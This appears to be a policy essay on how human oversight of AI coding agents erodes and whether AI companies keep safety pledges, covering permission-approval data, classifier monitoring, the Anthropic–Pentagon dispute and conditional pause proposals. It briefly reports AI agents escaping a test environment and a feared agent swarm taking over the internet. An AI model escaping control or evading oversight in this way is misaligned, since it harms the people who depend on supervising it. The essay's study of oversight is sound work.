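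Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic found that people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but Claude inferred the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and they suggest that users were mostly trying to get the job done. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). An interruption rate doesn't measure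 whether anyone would notice a dangerous action.

Humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, possibly because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

By August 2026 users were approving 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading them. But a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed before starting work. People seem to use their judgement much more when deciding what the agent should do than when deciding whether it may run one more command.

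### Does the person improve the result?

A reviewer improves on an AI system only by knowing when it is wrong. Suppose the system gets 95 of 100 tasks right and a reviewer overrules it on ten. If the reviewer corrects three mistakes but makes seven correct results wrong, the number of correct tasks falls to 91.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and found that this kind of loss was common. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was the better performer and to hurt when the AI was. Losses were more typical of tasks that required a decision, as approving an AI's work does. The AI systems in those experiments were much weaker than current ones, so the AI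 is probably the better performer more often now.

Human reviewers did even worse in a more recent test. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. A separate AI classifier that screens each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers stopped only six of those, or about 5%, so they were even less useful than usual in the cases where the firm needed them. Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is less than one percentage point better than the check alone.

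The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so someone protecting a real database might check more carefully. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want this result, since it was about to make the automated check the default on several of its plans. Its data from real use also favor the automated check, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

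People keep their authority by setting the agent's limits in advance and stepping in when it gets stuck. Claude Code goes back to asking for approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. The automated check doesn't give people authority, however good it is. It is another AI system and could share blind spots with the agent it screens. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

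Medicine makes a better case for keeping people involved. In Sweden's MASAI trial (Hernström et al., *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025), nearly 106,000 women had mammograms with or without AI support. Two radiologists normally read every image. In the AI group, software saved labour by sending low-risk images to one radiologist and only high-risk images to two. It also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists still decided whom to recall. They found 29% more cancers than radiologists in the group without AI, with 44% fewer readings and without a significant increase in false alarms.

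### How oversight becomes nominal

Firms usually stop checking because the volume of work grows until checking is impossible, and rarely because they decide to stop. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, describes how agents moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and integrating it, and recalls spending days on a feature that left someone an enormous set of changes to read. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* shows the scale of the change, since the share was 25% in 2024.

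Reviewers also learn to defer with experience. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a person who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time and gets through the queue fastest. In Anthropic's test, people refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. At 12 reviews an hour, a reviewer would reach 50 requests in a little over four hours. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists what programmers do when an agent wants approval, including "squinting at the diff" (the list of changed lines) and letting the agent be responsible. OpenAI's coding tool Codex can hand some of these approvals to a second agent.

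Managers can add to the pressure by setting targets for agent use. According to TechSpot, Meta wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025. A target like that rewards staff for using agents, but not for reading a change slowly or rejecting it.

A restraint agreement that required human approval of every action would produce many more requests, making people more likely to stop reading them. It could leave people with less real authority than an agreement that covered a few important decisions and gave them time to think.

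### Must firms drop human control to compete?

The claim that competition forces firms to give up human control is strongest when the alternative is having a person approve every action. In the worked example, a firm that does this loses five-sixths of each agent's potential output, and no firm could sustain that loss for long against a rival that had stopped requiring approval. If a person approves only irreversible actions and the queue is short, the loss is about 9%. Firms therefore have much less to gain by breaking an agreement that asks only for selective control.

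Actual savings appear to be smaller than sixfold, even when firms stop requiring a person to approve each action. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted the automated check submit about 25% more code changes. If the check caused the whole increase, firms that keep manual approval give up a fifth of their possible output. The check may well have caused less of the increase, because the users who were keen to adopt it may already have been more productive. The extra changes may also have to wait for a colleague to review them.

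Some firms schedule the work so that waiting for human review adds almost no delay. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight, and their finished changes are ready for review by morning. This won't work when an agent must respond quickly, as in defending a network against an automated attack. In those cases, a firm can authorize the agent in advance to take reversible steps, such as disconnecting a computer, and require approval for anything that would destroy data.

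There is weaker evidence that human control attracts buyers. Anthropic initially left the automated check off by default for its largest business customers so their administrators could review the change first, which suggests that they want a say. But the customers Anthropic names mostly wanted fewer interruptions. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted the check because constant approval requests were pushing its engineers to bypass permissions entirely.

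Insurers could give firms a stronger reason to keep a person in control. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A firm facing such an exclusion might agree to have a person approve the AI's output in order to get cover. But the insurer would need some way to tell whether reviewers read what they approve.

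Requiring human control also adds little work at present, because AI still needs people for many tasks. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some parts of the company's AI research, but that people remained involved and the research overall had not sped up significantly. If nine in ten code changes at such a company needed a person anyway, a rule that put a person on every change would add only about 11% to the number that people handle. If only two in ten needed a person, the same rule would multiply that number by five. The need for people may already be shrinking. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, in an interview published on 29 November, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in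 the laboratory's growing capabilities.

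## Have AI companies kept their promises under competitive pressure?

AI companies have mostly kept promises that required little of them, and have loosened or dropped several that might have slowed them down or kept them out of a market. The clearest exception is Anthropic, which lost its US military contracts in 2026 because it would not let the Defense Department use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI reached its own deal with the department the same day the government announced the penalty.

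### The White House pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Their promises included testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and marking AI-generated sound and images. The commitments did not require a person to approve anything an AI system does, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

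In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the 16 signatories had done by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's own publications for evidence. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%.

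Some promises fared much better than others.

| What the companies had promised | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report what their models should not be used for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Test for every type of risk named in the pledge | 2 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
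| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company described its models' capabilities, which it would have done anyway to sell the models. Security is expensive and customers can't see it, and the commitment to protect model weights scored 17% on average (one passage in the paper gives 23%), with 11 companies scoring zero. Cost doesn't fully explain the low scores, because rewards for reporting flaws are fairly cheap and work best when a company advertises them, yet the commitment to offer them scored only 34%.

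A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how would also score zero. A high score does not prove that the pledge changed anything. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group scored higher because the commitments were closer to what it already did. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the others, though membership itself earned most of them a point for sharing information about risks.

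The wording also made some of the promises hard to break. For example, the signatories "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is unclear what would count as a breach. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so companies behind the leaders had promised very little. The September version instead tied the commitments to each company's own best model.

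### A deadline that eight companies missed

Sixteen companies made a more specific promise when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. If it could not, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

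By March 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to a count by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They included all six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Elon Musk's xAI met the deadline with a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took six. Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China were among the companies that had published nothing. The governments that had hosted the summit imposed no penalty, and other signatories could not tell whether a company that had not published was late or had given up.

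The frameworks that did appear let each company set its own thresholds, so a company could later change the threshold at which it had promised to stop.

It is also harder for companies to follow a safety framework when they are moving fast than to publish one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, when its rivals were also releasing models, and published the model's safety documentation about three weeks later. In 2023 it had promised the White House that it would publish reports on all significant new public models. Google explained the delay by saying that the first release was experimental, but the public was already using it.

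### Promises about weapons

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers published an open letter pledging not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. A year earlier, a gun maker had displayed a rifle mounted on a robot dog from Ghost Robotics, a competitor that did not sign. The six argued that armed robots would damage public trust in the whole technology. They sold mainly to industry and researchers, so the promise suited their business.

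The letter's signatories promised to review what customers intended to do with their robots, but only "when possible", and customers turned out to be the weak point. One signatory, the Chinese company Unitree, sells robot dogs cheaply enough for hobbyists. In 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers exercising with rifle-carrying robot dogs that looked like Unitree's. Unitree has said that it does not sell to the military, which may well be true, because anyone can buy one of its robots and attach a gun to it.

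Google made its weapons pledge alone in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. It published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Google did not renew the Maven contract. That October it also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it may have given up less than it appeared to by withdrawing.

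On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles that dropped the list and instead promised human oversight and respect for international law. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, pointed to "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it. They did not mention the deleted list.

Competition only partly explains why Google dropped its pledge. Google had kept it for almost seven years while Microsoft and Amazon, which had never made a similar one, were free to take the work it ruled out. By 2025, however, that work was worth more because the Pentagon wanted general-purpose AI models and other developers had begun to supply them.

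OpenAI had already dropped a broader ban with even less notice. Its usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when OpenAI removed the phrase in what it presented as a rewrite for clarity. The public learned of the change from a journalist at The Intercept. OpenAI kept its ban on using its models to develop weapons.

### Safety policies with an exit

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards that a dangerous model needs. Since April 2025 it has said that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival.

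OpenAI broke no promise by adding the clause, and its conditions are stricter than press accounts often suggested. But OpenAI decides whether those conditions are met, and rivals can no longer rely on the framework as a fixed standard.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their capabilities outrun the company's safety procedures.

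Anthropic had already cut back the policy several times before it dropped this promise, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). In October 2024 it doubled the interval between full assessments to six months, because testing every three months had left teams too little time to improve the tests. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level one level in advance. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its third level of security had to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model at that level.

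Anthropic gave a reason for each change and also made parts of the policy stricter, for example by adding a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Even so, the timing of the May change looks bad, because it eased a requirement just before that requirement began to matter.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic describes this as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*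 quotes an Anthropic executive who told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

An appendix to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy keeps part of the old promise. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, it will match their precautions and delay if necessary. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition applies. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still includes the appendix.

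Version 3.0 also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts are to review some of these reports. This lets outsiders see more of what the company is doing, though they have less assurance than before that it would stop.

Anthropic had always described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a living document, and it followed its own procedure for changing it. Even so, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders saw a broken commitment and asked why anyone else should make one if Anthropic could not keep its own. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the old version as a commitment to pause. A reader of the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

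Anthropic writes in the policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses and the others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". Competition had therefore not yet forced the company to choose between its promise and its competitive position, but it expected to face that choice and withdrew the promise. Withdrawing it openly was more honest than waiting to break it in secret, but Anthropic had still kept the promise only while doing so didn't require a pause.

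### Anthropic and the Pentagon

On the day Version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic's Dario Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to discuss a different limit, on the military's use of Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see how the military used its models and had no technical means of enforcing these terms.

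In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to drop the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It said that Claude could not reliably carry out such warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

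At the February meeting, Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to deal with sabotage by adversaries, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. The two threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

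Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Also that day, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop all business with the company, including work unrelated to defence.

The designation threatened more than the agreement worth up to $200 million that the department had awarded Anthropic in 2025. The company feared that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration.

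In the two-firm example, a firm that holds back alone loses only the business its rival takes. Here the customer also imposed a penalty much larger than the lost sale, and the presence of willing rivals made that easier to do.

### The terms that rivals accepted

OpenAI agreed terms with the Department of War on 27 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines, including mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, and says that several other laboratories generally share them. Yet the contract allows the AI to be used for "all lawful purposes", and forbids it to direct autonomous weapons independently where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The limit on weapons therefore depends on the government's own rules. The Pentagon directive cited in the contract calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment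 over the use of force", which does not necessarily require a person to control each strike.

OpenAI argues that its deal protects people better than Anthropic's did. It says that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stood at the time, so the government can't loosen the limits by changing them. OpenAI also runs the models in the cloud rather than on weapons, operates its own safety filters and keeps security-cleared staff involved. A weakly worded contract with working checks could protect people better than a strongly worded one that nobody can enforce. But it is unclear from the published clauses whether OpenAI's filters and staff can block a use that the department considers lawful.

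Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claims about surveillance misleading at best, and Amodei told his employees the arrangement was "safety theater". On 2 March OpenAI announced another clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through commercially bought personal data. Public criticism may have helped tighten the terms, although OpenAI said it added the clause to make its principles clearer.

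OpenAI also opposed the designation and asked the department to offer every laboratory the same terms. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed court papers supporting Anthropic, but both companies kept selling to the department. In May the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, to put AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use", as DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) reported. Google's terms reportedly allow "any lawful government purpose", according to Hiru News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*.

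Anthropic kept its own limit but did not get the military to follow it. The laboratories that claimed to share the red lines had similar policies but no agreement with one another. If they had all refused to sell without those red lines, Hegseth could not have pointed to other vendors.

The government's side has a serious case. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations, and a supplier's restriction does take some decisions away from officials who answer to voters. Anthropic accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but held that a seller may decline to provide a product for work the product can't do safely. The dispute was partly about which people should have authority over AI, as well as how much authority people should have.

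### The courts so far

On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely for Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what the law on supply chain risks allows. She also noted that officials kept negotiating after designating the company a supply chain risk, that one wrote that the two sides were "very close", and that officials later discussed how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model. The government evidently still wanted the technology, which gave the company some bargaining power.

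But the ruling protects Anthropic's right to criticize the government and does not require the department to accept the company's limits. Lin wrote that the department remains free to choose another vendor.

A federal appeals court in Washington then voted two to one on 25 September to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. Lin had found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot shut down or alter a model once the military has deployed it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block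 US Supply-Risk Label*.

The Department of War has cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, begun removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

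### Which promises last?

Vague promises have survived longest, mainly because nobody can show that a company has broken them. No signatory has needed to withdraw its general commitment to empower safety teams, for example. A company that makes a specific promise eventually has to either keep it at some disadvantage to itself or withdraw it publicly, so specific promises are more useful to rivals who want to know where they stand.

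AI companies have kept some specific promises and dropped others. Google withdrew its weapons pledge and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, but Anthropic kept its two military restrictions under far heavier pressure. This may be because the restrictions put less of its business at risk. Anthropic could lose the Pentagon as a customer and still sell to everyone else, whereas a long pause would have weakened all its products. The military restrictions also covered uses that Anthropic could refuse immediately, while the pause depended on the company later making a judgement about danger that went against its own interest.

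Anthropic has also accepted smaller costs to follow its safety policy. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it added filters that screen users' prompts and the model's answers. An earlier research version of these filters increased the computing needed to run a model by about 24%. Anthropic accepted that kind of expense while its rivals were cutting prices, although adding filters is far less expensive than stopping would be.

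Companies have backed away from their promises in different ways. Anthropic explained its withdrawal at length, and OpenAI published its clause about rivals before using it. Google removed a list without pointing it out, and the companies that missed the Seoul deadline mostly let it pass without explanation. Anthropic's openness drew heavy criticism, which might encourage the next company to withdraw quietly. Laws such as California's, which penalizes large developers for breaking their own published safety frameworks, encourage openness by making a secret breach riskier than an open revision.

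Competition was seldom the whole cause. Google changed its position after years of competing with less restricted rivals. No rival had yet forced Anthropic to choose between pausing and keeping up when it gave up its promise to pause. In the Pentagon dispute, the pressure came from a customer, although that customer could turn to rivals. Still, a firm that cites competitive damage it has yet to suffer is not necessarily making an excuse, because expecting a race gives it a reason to move first.

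When a company blames competition for going back on a promise, one way to judge its sincerity is to see whether it offers to accept the same limit once its rivals are bound too. Anthropic passes this test, at least on paper, because its appendix restores some of the promise when competitors take similar precautions, and it has since called for the whole industry to slow down. Google made no such offer when it dropped its weapons pledge.

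## Will rivals hold back if each promises to do so only when the others do?

Rivals have not yet held back on these terms. On 12 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) endorsed a slower pace of AI development within nine hours. By early December they still had no public agreement on how much slower, starting when, or who would check. Some companies slowed down a little in 2026, but they acted alone, after an accident or out of caution, rather than in response to a rival's restraint.

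### Why everyone may wait

A conditional pledge protects a firm from the outcome it fears most, in which it slows down and its rival doesn't. The same condition makes the pledge easy to make, because if every developer waits for the others to slow down first, they can all race at full speed without breaking it.

One firm's reluctance can keep all the others from slowing down. Suppose one of six developers will slow down alone, a second will follow once one rival has slowed, a third once two have, and so on up to the sixth, which will slow only after the other five have. All six will slow down. But if the first developer also decides to wait for a rival, none of them will, even though the other five are as willing as before.

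Treaties can keep countries from waiting for one another by letting them join first and take on the obligations together once enough have joined. The Paris climate agreement took effect once 55 countries producing 55% of emissions had joined, which took less than a year. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 but needs 44 named countries to ratify it, and it is still not in force. AI developers would also have to choose how many companies must join before a pledge takes effect. If every company must join, any one of them can block the pledge. With a lower threshold it could start sooner, but its members would have to worry about competitors that haven't joined.

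Somebody also has to decide when the danger is great enough to slow down. In its safety policy, OpenAI promises to pause development at a "critical" level of risk until it can build better controls. After its agents broke out of a test environment in July, several outside experts thought the episode might have reached that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A company making a conditional pledge would have to judge its rivals' conduct as well as its own, and it would benefit from concluding that they had cheated.

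### The six-month pause of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and asked governments to impose one if the laboratories refused.

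No laboratory paused in response to the letter. Google announced in May that it was training its Gemini model, and Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI in July. Altman did say in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. That may just have been the company's schedule, but an outsider could hardly have distinguished it from a pause.

Amodei thinks the proposal made little sense at the time, because laboratories had no good use for the extra months. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that current models are capable enough to make the extra time useful. The argument is reasonable, but a developer could use it to put off any pause, because next year's models will be even more informative.

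### Anthropic's offer in June

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, set out the company's own conditions for a pause. The report warned that AI might soon build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. It also disclosed that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025.

Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, but it did not propose to pause by itself. It argued that pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to whichever company carried on, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. A real slowdown would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. PYMNTS fairly summarizes this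 position in its headline, *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does*. Quartz quotes the company's warning that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

The proposal left open what would start the pause, what would end it and who would oversee it. Anthropic pointed to agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The best known agreement, which took effect in 1988, had only two parties, who could inspect each other's bases and count the missiles. It ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. An agreement on AI would involve more parties, and they would have nothing as easy to count as missiles.

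Many observers doubted that Anthropic meant it. The company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing the week before, at a valuation of $965 billion, and Fortune (2026) reported suspicions that the warning was partly meant to stir up interest. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". But a company that sincerely wants a joint slowdown can also go at full speed until it gets one, so a conditional pledge is hard to test before there is an agreement.

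OpenAI disagreed about who should decide, arguing in a report published the day before Anthropic's that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A Council on Foreign Relations article argued that the race can't slow down at all and described the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control.

In a thread that Willison (2026) reproduces, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Jeremy Howard suggested that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else should have access to it. He argued that, by definition, the frontier would then stop advancing, but a rival could use the top model to build a better one. The rule would still stop the leader from pulling further ahead, and it wouldn't depend on promises from anyone else. Howard doesn't want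 a slowdown himself, but his point was that a leader who calls for one could go first.

### From the July statement to the September essay

The "Pacing the Frontier" statement of 28 July was a joint appeal by employees of rival laboratories. Its signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They did not ask any company to slow down, and they asked Washington only to help develop the tools for pacing, which they said the world lacked. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later. Their signatures did not commit their employers to anything.

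Amodei went further on 12 September in the first of his two essays on pacing. He was worried that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that OpenAI's escaped agents had behaved like a fanatical collective. In six to twelve months, he feared, a more capable swarm could take over the internet by infecting computers and controlling them remotely. He proposed three steps:

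1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access to its work.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which doesn't slow anything directly but could help rivals believe one another later. The second step contains the limit on speed, which depends on other companies and the government. For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He ranked a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, as the easiest, testing models before release as harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI as harder still.

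Amodei's rivals quickly supported him. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei published at 10 a.m. Washington time, and Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Musk's support was the most surprising, because he had not joined the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown.

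None of the three replies specified a speed or a date. More concretely, Altman said that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators and did not need to wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. He also announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Giving up a listing for the year is a better sign of sincerity than an online post, though OpenAI could have had other reasons to wait.

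### Washington's answer

The companies had asked for the government's help, but the president did not offer it. The next day, Donald Trump said that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He then dismissed calls for regulation and said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that Trump sees leadership in AI as a contest with China, and that a divided Congress was unlikely to pass major safety legislation before a serious incident.

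Yet this administration had already delayed models more than any pledge had. Over the summer, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. The government was willing to hold back particular models that alarmed it, but not to set a general pace.

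On 29 September Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). They agreed to four layers of protection for frontier models: internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary but "morally binding", and leaves room for later federal legislation (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). In December Reuters reported that the six companies had until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

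None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI or requires a person to make any decision. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its own controls even as its models improve at record speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The standards due in January could still help keep humans in charge if they specify, for example, which of an AI agent's actions need human approval.

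The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Its terms, described in The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), are looser than the accord's.

| | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Six, including Google and Meta | Ten, including Microsoft but not Google or Meta |
| Governments | The United States | Six, including France and Canada, but not the United States or China |
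| Outside checks | Independent audits | Testing "where appropriate" |
| Sharing of information | Not one of the four layers | Alerts about serious incidents |
| Deadlines | 31 December and 31 January | None |
| Shared limits | None on pace | None on risk |

OpenAI and Anthropic signed both. The Paris Call provides for companies to warn each other about incidents. A conditional pledge would need this too, because companies that share warnings are more likely to agree on when the danger has grown. But neither text obliges a company to respond to a warning.

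### Has anyone slowed down?

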